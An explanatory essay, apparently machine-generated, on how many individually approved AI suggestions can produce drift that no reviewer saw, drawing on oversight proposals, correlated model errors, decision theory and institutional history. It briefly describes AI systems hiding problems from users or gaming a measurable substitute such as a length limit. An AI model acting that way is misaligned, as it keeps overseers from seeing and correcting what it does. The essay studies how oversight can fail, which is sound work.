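# How individually reviewed AI-assisted actions add up to outcomes no reviewer saw

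## What it means to review each step but not the whole

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have it propose actions and leave the decision to a person. The system drafts a change to a program, a reply to a customer or a new clause for the staff handbook, and an employee reads the draft and approves, edits or rejects it. A person therefore decides on each action, but nobody decides whether the combined result is acceptable unless someone takes on that job separately.

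AI safety researchers care about reviewing individual steps because it is one of the simplest ways to keep people in charge of a capable system. How much it achieves depends on what approving each step implies about the combined outcome.

### A firm that approves 10,000 suggestions

An imaginary firm sells furniture online. Over one year its staff approve 10,000 AI suggestions: 6,000 changes to the code behind its website and warehouse, 3,500 replies to customers and 500 edits to its internal rules. They approve about 40 per working day across the firm, so nobody has to rush. Somebody reads each suggestion, understands it and could defend it if asked.

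These employees do *per-action review*, in which a person examines one proposed action and approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. The suggestions also have *step-level legibility*, which means that a reviewer can understand what a single action does and why. Both terms describe single actions, while *system-level direction* is where the codebase, the correspondence and the rulebook are heading as the actions accumulate. The firm could have perfect per-action review and step-level legibility and still know very little about the system-level direction.

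Suppose that 40 of the 500 rule edits touch the returns policy. One edit asks customers for an order number, because staff were losing time on searches. Another asks for a photograph of the damage, because the firm had refunded some sofas that turned out to be intact. Each edit has a reason like these, and each lowers the number of legitimate returns that go through by 1%. The reviewer compares the new wording with last week's, sees a real benefit and a small drawback, and defensibly approves each edit. But 0.99 to the power of 40 is about 0.67, so by December about a third of the legitimate returns that would have succeeded in January no longer do. If somebody had proposed the combined change to the board in January, the board might well have refused it.

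This is *aggregate illegibility*, in which people understood each action but nobody foresaw or understands the combined effect. The policy's gradual departure from what the firm intended, through steps that each passed as acceptable, is *drift*. It had two causes here. The reviewer's *baseline*, the state against which a reviewer compares a proposed change, was last week's policy rather than January's. The edits also had a *systematic tilt*, a small bias in the same direction. If 20 of them had tightened the policy by 1% and the other 20 had loosened it by 1%, 99.8% of January's returns would still have gone through at the end of the year, and the short baseline would have done no damage.

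"Nobody understands" can describe quite different situations. The firm could compare the January and December versions of its returns policy and find the problem within an hour, but it never has. The 6,000 code changes may be a harder case. Possibly no employee could read the resulting program and predict how it will behave on the busiest day of the year, however much time the firm allowed. A scheduled comparison would fix the returns policy but might not do much for the code.

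### Unseen, unintended, harmful

Nobody saw the combined effect of the returns policy, nobody intended it, and it hurt customers. Any one of these problems can occur without the others.

An effect can be unseen and still be both intended and good. Say the head of customer service asks in January for plainer language, and the staff favour plainer drafts all year. By December the letters are much easier to read, but nobody has gone back to check. An effect can also be unintended but visible and harmless. The AI system might tend to suggest one programming language over another, so that the codebase slowly shifts towards it, and the engineers see this on a monthly chart and let it continue. Harm can also be both intended and visible. Management might decide to make refunds hard to get, push the change through in 40 small edits and track the falling payouts. Customers lose just as much as they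 would if the change were accidental, but management chose the result and saw it happen. Someone could also deliberately split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent.

Evidence that an outcome occurred doesn't show whether anyone saw it coming. If researchers measure more duplicated code after a team adopts an AI assistant, they have found a change in the codebase, and perhaps a harm. They would need interviews or internal documents to learn whether the team expected the duplication or decided the extra speed was worth it. Claims that nobody noticed also need care in a firm of any size, because an accountant may have noticed the drop in refunds in June and had no reason to mention it to the people approving the edits.

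This problem differs from *rubber-stamping*, which is approval without real examination. A rough test is to imagine giving the same reviewer an unhurried hour with the same single item. If the reviewer would then have found a bug, or a false statement to a customer, the original review was careless. With the returns edits, the reviewer would still have approved each one, because each was reasonable. The firm could hire better reviewers, or twice as many, and still end up with the same policy.

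The test is unclear in one kind of case. A reviewer with an hour to spare might look up the January policy, and would then be reviewing more than the one edit. How much of this checking a firm can expect from a competent reviewer is partly a matter of convention, and someone who expects a lot of it will classify more cases as carelessness. A firm can easily suffer from both failures, since each becomes more likely as the number of suggestions grows.

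### How a pull request works

Much of the evidence on accumulated changes comes from software, because software teams record each change and who approved it. They usually review code one *pull request* at a time. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the shared codebase. Its author, who may be a person or an AI system, edits a separate copy of the code (a "branch") and opens the request with a title and a short explanation. The review tool shows a "diff", which marks the lines removed and added, with a few unchanged lines around them for context. Automated tests usually run on the proposed version. One or more colleagues read the diff, comment on particular lines, and either ask for changes or approve. Once the request is approved and the tests pass, somebody merges the branch, and the next author starts from a codebase that includes the change.

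A reviewer sees a pull request as a set of changes to a recent version of the code, often only days old. If the pull request adds a function that calculates delivery prices, the diff shows that function in full, but not the eight near-copies already in the codebase, which different people have approved since the spring. Good reviewers often look for such copies, and many teams discuss the design before a large change. But the reviewer is deciding whether to merge this pull request, and it is awkward to reject a tidy forty-line fix because the program as a whole has become hard to follow. Doing so would hold up a colleague's work over a problem that the work barely affects.

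AI systems now review code too. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced a tool that sends a team of AI agents to look for bugs in each pull request, though a person still has to sign off, according to Interview Kickstart's *Claude Code Now Uses AI Agents to Review Pull Requests*. Anthropic's announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, explains why the company built the tool. Customers reported that many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads", and only 16% of Anthropic's own pull requests had drawn substantive comments before the tool came in. Such skimming is close to rubber-stamping, but the 16% is harder to interpret, because a pull request with nothing wrong may also pass without comment. The tool mainly addresses careless review. Its agents may read more carefully than a tired engineer, but they also review one pull request at a time.

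At some firms, nearly the whole product is now AI-written code that passes through this kind of review. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported on the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 ahead of its stock market listing. Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and engineers increasingly direct and review that work instead of writing code line by line. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude's share of merged production code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025.

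These percentages give only a rough sense of scale. Montoro points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that the share may depend heavily on whether one counts throwaway scripts. A high share of AI-written code also doesn't show how well people reviewed it or in what direction the codebase is developing.

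### The safety claim

The argument for per-action review as a safety measure is roughly that if the AI system only suggests and people approve each step, people remain the agents, because nothing happens without somebody's consent and people can see what is being done. In the furniture firm, somebody consented to each of the 10,000 actions and could see what was being done. It is an open question whether the same is true of the returns policy and the codebase as a whole.

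The researcher Paul Christiano made a related claim in 2014, when he described approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating, rather than pursuing a goal by whatever means work. Christiano's main argument was that this design handles designers' mistakes better. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to conceal problems from its users, whereas a system that follows an apathetic overseer's ratings will probably just do mediocre work, which the overseer will notice. If the overseer is coherent, steps that the overseer rates highly lead to overall behaviour that the overseer would approve of. The furniture firm's reviewers aren't foolish, but they fail this condition because they accept 40 edits one at a time that they would reject as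 a whole.

Christiano noted in the 2014 proposal that an agent assembled from approval-directed components is not the same as an approval-directed agent with the same overseer, and that the assembled agent may make decisions too subtle for the overseer to understand. Christiano regarded this as an advantage, but to someone who relies on approval to keep sight of what a system does, it looks more like the problem.

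Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued in 2022 for supervising process rather than outcomes. When developers train a system on its final results, they reward anything that raises the score, which can eventually include corrupting the measurement. Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed breaking a long task into short steps that make sense on their own, and judging each step by whether it is the right thing to do. If people understand the role of every component and have good arguments that it will fill that role, they may avoid systems that game their evaluations. *thoughts on process based supervision 1* reports that the writer Holden Karnofsky took up the idea from Stuhlmüller and Byun, credited it mainly to Christiano, and called it process-based supervision. It is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and researchers have since tried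 this form in training.

Stuhlmüller and Byun favour supervising process partly because it works where data on outcomes is hard or impossible to get, as with long-range policy. But in those cases nobody can easily check the whole afterwards, so a good result depends entirely on the quality of the steps. One reader of their post doubted that good steps would be enough. The reader suggested that, as complexity grows, a system optimised for a known outcome may be easier to predict than an equally capable program of thousands of lines that people wrote by hand.

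Both proposals concern the design and training of AI systems. Neither promises that a company can steer its codebase by approving pull requests, so a failure of the workplace version would not automatically refute them. The workplace version also assumes that the AI "only suggests", which is becoming less accurate. By Anthropic's measure, Claude already "leads" 26% of the AI research and development inside the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). But Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that it did not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding, as Europa Press reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). That oversight and understanding could be of each step or of the whole.

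### The opposing worry

Christiano also wrote one of the best-known statements of the opposing worry, *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the gap between goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. He argues that machine learning widens this gap because it makes trial and error on measurable goals much more powerful. In his scenario, people notice and patch the resulting problems for a while, but the patching eventually becomes too complicated for human reasoning. Society ends up on a course nobody would have picked, perhaps without any definite moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

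In the comments below the post, Christiano wrote that developers could probably build systems that take only actions predicted to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. He added that the situation could still go badly wrong while the videos looked fine, because recognising the trouble would require understanding facts that are beyond human comprehension. The post describes a scenario in which people fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want, but Christiano's median expectation was that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the slow version of the scenario is likely enough to worry about, though it concedes that none of its three objections is decisive.

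*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the worry to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests tolerably well because they needed human labour and cooperation, and that this pressure weakens as AI replaces people. Societies can then drift away from human interests even if each AI system follows the local specification of its goals. They also describe governments in which officials keep formal authority, but the decision processes are too complex for meaningful human review or the review itself depends on more AI. This resembles the problem with the furniture firm's codebase, at the scale of a state, although most of their argument concerns people who have lost their role, not people who approve suggestions all day.

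*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This objection carries some weight against predictions about civilisation, but much less against the workplace question, because a firm can lose track of its own returns policy with the AI tools it already has.

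## Formal arguments: when checks on single steps guarantee something about the whole

A reviewer who approves a step checks a property of that step, such as whether a new rule is fair. Whether the finished rulebook is also fair depends on how the rules combine, which is largely a mathematical question. The whole can go wrong in at least four ways even when every check is sound. For some properties, though, checking each step does guarantee the whole, and a firm can often work out in advance which properties those are.

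### A tilt too small to see in one action

Suppose the furniture firm's AI system drafts replies that offer compensation for late deliveries. Reasonable people disagree about the right amount, and the offers vary randomly, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of a random error) of £10. The average offer is also £1 too low, a systematic tilt of 0.1 standard deviations per action.

The reviewer watches for stinginess by taking a second look at any offer more than £16.45 below the mark, a threshold an even-handed drafter would cross only 5% of the time. The stingy system crosses it about 6% of the time. One extra second look per hundred offers gives the reviewer almost no reason to suspect anything, and each low offer is still defensible enough to send.

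Over 10,000 offers, which the firm sends in a little under three years, the £1 shortfalls add up to £10,000. The random errors largely cancel, because their sum grows only with the square root of the number of offers. They move the total by about £1,000 either way, a tenth of the shortfall.

Someone who averaged the offers would find the tilt much sooner. *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute NIST, derives the usual sample-size formula for proportions, and the method for averages is similar. Here it gives (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.1², or about 620 offers, which is nine weeks of replies. The 1.645 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detection at 80%. The calculation assumes that the firm has an independent figure for the right amount in each case. For compensation, it could get these figures by asking a panel to price a sample, but it's hard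 to see an equivalent for the clarity of a program.

### Why errors may fail to cancel

The £1,000 figure also assumes that the errors are independent. If each error has variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation) and any two errors have correlation ρ, then the average of N errors has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

The textbook chapter *Random Forests* uses this formula to explain the limits of averaging many predictions. As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first remains. Averaging also does not change any bias that the predictions share.

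Very small correlations matter at this scale. With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 offers, the total typically ends up about £10,000 from where it should be, ten times as far as with independent errors. This can move the total as far as the £1 tilt does, even if the system's designers did not tend to err on the low side.

One model shared across the firm is a likely source of such correlation. If twenty clerks wrote the offers, some would be generous and some strict, and much of the difference would average out. A single model has the same training and instructions in every case. If it underestimates the nuisance of a missed delivery slot, it probably does so in all the replies about missed slots. For a firm that has settled on one model, the shared part of the error is constant, so it is a systematic tilt that the test on 620 offers would detect.

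Damage can also grow faster than the total. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models farms that take advice from the same system, so a shared error makes them all over-apply or under-apply fertilizer at once. In the model, the damage rises with the square of the combined imbalance. If damage grows that way, the tilt of 1,000 units would do a hundred times as much damage as the independent noise of 100.

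A firm that uses several models, or has one AI system review another's drafts, gets fewer independent checks than it has models, because the models often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, using items that 100 people had already labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. If errors have an average correlation of ρ, n votes are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so the nine were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different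 families. Getting the second opinion from a different supplier therefore removes some of the overlap but leaves most of it.

The models also tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that fail a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Improving the models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models overlap more in their errors.

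These studies compare different models on the same item, so they don't measure the ρ in the firm's formula, which is the correlation between one model's errors on different tasks. They mainly weaken the case for a proposed remedy. They also give a reason to be careful with pooled tests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a test that treated ten AI judges' votes as independent gave a significant result on 79% of panels, compared with 52% for a test that counted each compared pair only once.

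To do harm, errors that AI systems share must also reach people's decisions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. That figure is somewhat inflated because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Spiro detected no influence of the models on the forecasts of a skilled online community, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one estimated. Those forecasters could also choose whether to consult a model, whereas an employee who approves a draft containing an error sends that error directly to the customer.

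Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are less worried about shared algorithms. Raghavan had earlier proved with Jon Kleinberg that adopting one superior algorithm everywhere can leave society worse off, as *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) recounts. But Hedden and Raghavan, who write mainly about hiring, conclude that the common objections fail and that the better ones are not decisive. They point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all the outcomes come from a single ranking. Similarly, a tilt toward stingy drafts is easier to correct in one model than in twenty clerks with different habits, though the firm still has to look at the drafts together to benefit.

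### 499,500 pairs

Two edits to the firm's rules can do damage together even if each is harmless alone. One edit requires an order number with every return, which is almost no trouble for most customers because the number is in their confirmation email. Another removes order numbers from emails to customers who buy without an account, because somebody had used leaked numbers to look up home addresses. This is also almost no trouble, as long as nobody needs the number. With both edits in force, customers without an account can't return anything.

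A set of n changes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 changes form 499,500 pairs. At a minute per pair, checking them would take one person about four years of full-time work, and firms don't assign reviewers to pairs. If AI tools double the number of changes to 2,000, reviewers have twice as much to read, but there are about four times as many pairs. Some faults occur only when three changes are combined, and 1,000 changes form about 166 million triples.

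These numbers overstate the practical problem. Most pairs of changes are unrelated, and dividing a program into separate modules keeps it that way. If 1,000 changes are spread evenly across 50 truly separate modules, only 9,500 pairs share a module. Automated tests of the combined program catch the interactions that somebody thought to test for. Since changes arrive in order, the reviewer of the later change in a pair could in principle notice a clash, though the reviewer of the thousandth change would have to keep 999 earlier ones in mind. How many pairs clash is an empirical question. If one in 100,000 did, the firm would have about five such faults after 1,000 changes.

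### A baseline that moves

The firm's nightly stock count takes an hour. A developer proposes a useful feature that slows it by 1%, or 36 seconds, and the reviewer accepts. After 100 changes that each add 1%, the count takes about 162 minutes, because 1.01 to the power of 100 is about 2.7.

Unlike the stingy offers, these changes involve no noise. The review tool could print the exact slowdown beside each one, and the reviewer could be right every time that the feature is worth it. The problem, as with the returns policy, is that each change is compared with the previous day's program. A reviewer who allowed a total slowdown of 5%, measured against the original program, would have refused the fifth change.

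The tilt and the moving baseline can reinforce each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* concerns AI agents in financial markets, where each agent's actions change the situation the others respond to, so correlated errors can compound over time. A coding assistant is in a similar position when it bases its changes on existing code that it largely wrote.

It is hard to say at which step, if any, the reviewer made a mistake. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes the same problem using a person who wears a device that delivers electric current, with a dial that runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week the wearer may try out different settings, and then either stays put or advances by one in return for $10,000. The wearer can never turn the dial back. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so advancing for the money seems the better choice every time. At setting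 1,000 the wearer has $10 million and would give it all back to be free of the pain.

#### Is one of the steps a mistake?

On the orthodox view, at least one advance must be a bad bargain, because if harms and benefits simply add up, a thousand good bargains can't sum to a bad one. Elson defends this view in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* by comparing the case to the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. On nearly all theories of vagueness, the principle "one grain never matters" is false, although it may be indeterminate or unknowable which grain matters. Elson argues that "one more advance is always worth $10,000" is false in the same way.

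In a simplified version of Elson's model, each advance earns money worth 5 units, and total pain is 1.333 to the power of the setting. The tenth advance adds 4.4 units of pain and is worth taking, but the eleventh adds 5.9 and is not. By the sixteenth, the wearer is worse off than at zero, though each advance looked much like the one before.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy offered another orthodox reply, which uses the same idea as the pooled test on compensation offers. The wearer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. One setting might get the label "moderately painful" on 3.7% of tries and the next higher one on 4%. The wearer can't feel a difference between the two settings in a single comparison, but the difference in percentages is evidence that the higher setting hurts more. Telling 3.7% from 4% with the error rates used above would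 take about 51,000 tries at each setting.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reject this reply because the wearer may care only about how the current feels now, not about how often some label would apply. They also give a case in which the choices have no hidden difference. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The trade then never gets worse from one cigarette to the next, but a lifetime of smoking is still a disaster for someone who values health more than smoking. They conclude that the whole pattern of choices can be irrational although no single choice in it is. They call avoiding a life of pain a vague project because it requires the wearer to refuse the money at some point, but at no particular point. The wearer is therefore permitted to refuse even when another advance looks better.

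#### What to compare the next step with

Quinn's answer was that the wearer should choose a stopping point at the start and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this can't be the full explanation, because a wearer who drifted to 1,000 without ever making a plan has clearly gone wrong too. White also finds Tenenbaum and Raffman's account incomplete, because it doesn't settle when the permission to refuse applies. For example, someone writing an article near a leaking nuclear plant has a vague project that requires typing at some point, but that gives them no reason to stay and type.

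White proposes asking whether the next step could have belonged to a plan that it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, even if nobody did. It is a mistake to judge each setting only against the "shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor". To apply the rule, White borrows a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson. If neighbouring settings are too close to compare, the wearer should compare settings further apart, say 0, 50, 100 and so on, and stop at the highest one that is better than every earlier one in the series. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, likewise argues that moving up a setting can be better than staying put and still not be what the wearer ought to do.

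The dispute bears on what better reviewers could achieve. If Elson is right, at least one step is bad, and a reviewer who knew exactly how much harm each step does could refuse it, though real reviewers couldn't identify it. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, there may be no such step. In both cases, the reviewer needs something besides the latest version to compare with. Carlson's wide intervals are easy to copy, for example by comparing this month's stock count with last January's.

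The firm is in some ways better placed than the wearer, since it can usually undo a change. But White's rule fits the firm less well, because it applies only where someone had enough information at the start to plan. Nobody at the firm could have known in January which 100 features people would propose. The firm could still have made a rough plan, such as keeping the stock count under 90 minutes.

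### Approvals that contradict each other

The remaining failure is one of logic and can occur without any quantity building up. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

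| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker accepts only two of the three premises, so each sensibly votes against the sacrifice. But each premise has majority support, and under the company's own rule, accepting all three premises commits it to the sacrifice that every worker rejects. The majority judgments are therefore inconsistent, even though each worker's own judgments are consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

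They then prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Take a group of at least two people and a set of propositions that includes P, Q, "P and Q" and "not both P and Q". Each person's judgements are complete (for each proposition they accept either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). The theorem is that no procedure can always turn such judgements into a collective set with the same three virtues while meeting these conditions:

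- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of such individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Suppose a group has three people. Person 1 accepts both P and Q, person 2 accepts only P, and person 3 accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each, and "P and Q" has one. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts. If the group accepts propositions with two supporters, it accepts P, Q and "not both", which is a contradiction. If it rejects them, it rejects "not both", so by completeness it must accept "P and Q". That entails P, which the group has rejected, so its judgments are inconsistent in this case too.

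List and Pettit regard systematicity as the most debatable condition, and groups often avoid the impossibility result by dropping it. They can vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, whatever the members think of the conclusion. They can also give one person the final say, which drops anonymity. The problem doesn't arise if members' views happen to line up from left to right so that the median member agrees with the majority on everything. Mongin (2012) surveys later impossibility theorems and insists that the legal paradox that started this work, about courts of several judges, is a separate problem.

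The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the furniture firm, which assigns most suggestions to one reviewer and takes no votes. But that arrangement makes contradiction easier. If worker 1 decides whether the danger is serious, worker 2 whether the device is effective and the loss bearable, and worker 3 whether to buy the device, the firm ends up with the judgments in the bottom row of the table. The approvals can also be months apart. In an example of List and Pettit's, a political party decides in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it considers in September whether to cut spending elsewhere, few answers are consistent with its earlier decisions.

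### Invariants

Checking each step can guarantee a property of the whole when that property is an *invariant*, meaning that every permitted step preserves it. If the property holds at the start, it holds after one step, then after two, and by mathematical induction after 10,000. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, each entry debits and credits the same amount, so accounts that balance in January still balance in December, even if nobody adds up the whole ledger.

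Proofs of type safety use the same argument. A type system labels each piece of data with a type, such as number, text or list, and rejects programs that would mix types up, for example by multiplying a name by a number. To show that the system works, its designers prove two properties. Preservation means that a correctly typed program is still correctly typed after it runs one step. Progress means that a correctly typed program has either finished or can run another step. Together, they guarantee that the program never gets stuck on a meaningless operation, no matter how many steps it runs without anyone watching. Computers can now check far richer proofs of this kind about ordinary software.

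An invariant also removes the need to check the 499,500 pairs of changes, or the triples. The reviewer of change 1,000 needs to know only that the current program has the property and that this change preserves it, so 1,000 checks are enough. The moving baseline isn't a problem either, because the reviewer checks whether the new state is acceptable in itself. A rule such as "at most 1% slower than yesterday" compares only neighbouring states, so the slowdown can compound over a hundred repeats.

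The guarantee covers only the property being checked. Balanced accounts can record a steady loss, and a correctly typed program can charge every customer twice. The check also has to be strong enough to support the induction. If the firm wants to prevent two refunds for one order, a change that lets the warehouse issue refunds may look harmless to a reviewer who knows only that there have been no double refunds so far. Whether the change is safe depends on a further fact, such as that every refund first marks the order as refunded. That fact has to become part of the invariant, so that each reviewer checks it too. A single emergency fix that skips the check can also invalidate the guarantee for every later step.

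### Budgets

Many quantities can't stay constant, but a firm can still cap their total if it limits how much each step adds and counts the steps. Differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about people while revealing little about any one of them, is the standard example. A program answers questions about the data and adds random noise to each answer. An answer has privacy loss ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. When the program answers k questions, these factors multiply to at most e^(kε), so the total privacy loss is at most kε. This holds even if somebody chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

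With ε = 0.01, one answer changes the odds by about 1%, and 100 answers change them by a factor of up to 2.7. The arithmetic is the same as in the stock count, but someone running a private database sets a total ε beforehand, subtracts each answer's ε from it, and refuses further questions when it runs out.

The firm could treat its returns policy this way. If the board decides that at least 90% of the legitimate returns that succeeded in January must still succeed, the reviewer can approve ten edits that each lose 1%. An eleventh would lower the figure to 89.5%, so the reviewer would have to refuse it or find an edit that loosens the policy. Risks can be budgeted too, because the chance that at least one of several accidents happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however the accidents are related. If 50 changes each have at most a 0.1% chance of bringing down the website,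 the chance that at least one of them does is at most 5%.

Budgets fail when their entries are wrong, and wrong entries can let a tilt back in. If reviewers honestly judge that each of the 40 returns edits loses 0.2% when it really loses 1%, the ledger shows a loss of about 8% while the policy has lost a third. The entries therefore need to be upper limits or measurements, not best guesses. All the reviewers also have to share one budget. If customer service and the warehouse each keep a 10% budget for the same returns, customers can lose 19%.

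### Sorting an organisation's work

A firm can find out what per-action review guarantees about a property by first asking whether a reviewer who knows that the property holds now can tell that it will still hold after the step under review. If so, the property is an invariant. If not, the firm can ask whether each step's effect has a known upper limit, whether there is a rule for adding up the effects, and whether someone tracks the total and can refuse a step. If all three are true, the property is a budgeted quantity.

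| Property of the furniture firm's work | Kind | What each approval has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The program passes its type checker | Invariant | The checker accepts the changed program |
| The accounts balance | Invariant | Debits equal credits in the new entry |
| No clerk can both create and pay an invoice | Invariant | The change leaves no clerk with both permissions |
| The stock count takes under 90 minutes | Budget | The measured slowdown fits in the time left |
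| 90% of January's legitimate returns still succeed | Budget | An upper limit on returns lost fits in what remains |
| The program is easy to understand | Neither | No known check on one change is enough |
| The rules as a whole treat customers fairly | Neither | No known check on one edit is enough |

Properties can move between these groups. Freedom from contradictions is an invariant of the rulebook if the firm checks each new rule against all the existing ones, which is practical for 50 rules in a precise notation and much harder for 500 pages of ordinary prose. The stock count's running time belongs in the middle group only if somebody keeps the running total. Otherwise, checks on single steps protect it no more than they protect fairness.

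For a property in the last group, sound approvals don't rule out a bad outcome, so the firm depends on good habits, luck or a separate look at the whole. It can try to move such a property up a group by using a measurable substitute, such as a limit on the program's length in place of "easy to understand". But Christiano described a gap between what people can measure and what they want. An AI system can meet the length limit by packing the same logic into fewer, denser lines, which may make the program harder to follow.

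## Records of institutions: drift through properly approved decisions

Well before AI could suggest decisions, train passengers, government agencies, rocket engineers and judges made long series of small decisions that sometimes led to results few of the people involved wanted. The reasons varied, and in several cases someone foresaw the trouble but couldn't stop it.

### The Ithaca railway

The economist Alfred Kahn described one such result in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). Ithaca, New York, had lost its passenger trains. The train had been the only reliable way in and out of town in bad weather, but in good weather many travellers drove, flew or took the bus. Ticket sales stopped covering the extra cost of running passenger trains, and the railway ended the service.

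Each traveller had made a sensible choice about a single trip. One car journey had almost no effect on the railway's future, so nobody had a reason to take the train just to keep the service running. But the railway used total ticket sales to decide whether to run passenger trains at all. A resident who rarely took the train but valued having it available in snowstorms had no way to pay for that.

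Kahn proposed a test, which was to ask each resident how much they would have pledged per year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. In an invented example, 5,000 residents would each have pledged $30, or $150,000 in total, but they buy only $90,000 worth of tickets a year, and the trains cost $120,000 to run. The railway loses $30,000 a year and closes the line, although the pledges would have exceeded the cost by $30,000.

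Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces a passage in which Kahn argues that if a hundred consumers each choose x, their choices may add up to a market decision a hundred times as large. The same consumers might have voted against that decision if asked. They are "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

The case is weak evidence about Ithaca because Kahn did not survey the town, and his belief that people would have pledged more than they spent came from introspection. If the pledges would not have covered the running cost, the railway was right to close the line. The case is more useful as an explanation of how a series of good choices can remove an option that people want.

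It also shows that foreseeing an outcome may not be enough to prevent it. A traveller who had read the railway's accounts and expected the closure would still have gained nothing by buying one more ticket. The railway did look at the total, but it measured fares, which left out what the train was worth to people who weren't on it that day.

The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to land in 1982. Between 1950 and 1970, the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their marshland. Nobody planned the loss. Owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time and never considered how much marsh to keep. The loss was measured, but Odum's view that the public might well have supported preservation is again a guess. Odum wanted people to make such decisions at a higher level, as environmental law now often requires. He expected the decisions to return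 to the local level, though, because ruling on one tract is easier and politically safer than ruling on a coastline.

### Agencies and the coalitions that created them

When a legislature passes a law, it usually leaves the details to an agency, which makes thousands of smaller decisions about permits, inspections and payments. Political scientists call it bureaucratic drift when the agency's output moves away from what the legislators and president who agreed on the law wanted. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Matthew Stephenson distinguish drift from slack, in which officials spend time on unproductive things such as leisure. Slack resembles careless review, but an agency can drift even if its staff work hard on every file.

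"Drift" has other meanings in related work. *A Race for the Regs* identifies a distinct kind, coalitional drift, in which a new majority wins the next election and uses budgets and oversight to change the agency's direction. *Litigating Policy Drift* is about policy drift, in which the rules stay the same while the world changes, as when inflation reduces the value of a minimum wage fixed in dollars.

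Bureaucratic drift doesn't have to be gradual or hidden, so it is broader than drift through small approved steps. The standard model comes from *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989), which develops their 1987 paper and uses the US Clean Air Act as its main example. In a simple illustration, the strictness of pollution rules runs from 0 to 10. The House of Representatives wants 2, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 8, and they pass a law that means 5. The agency then enforces 7. Both chambers would like to restore 5, but the president prefers 7 and vetoes the attempt. Unless Congress can override vetoes, the agency can choose anything between 2 and 8 without being overruled, because at least one of the three will prefer its choice to the original bargain.

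In this model everybody can see exactly what the agency is doing, but the drift persists because undoing it takes more agreement than leaving it in place. A firm can have a mild version of this problem if its warehouse relies on a rule that customer service wants to withdraw.

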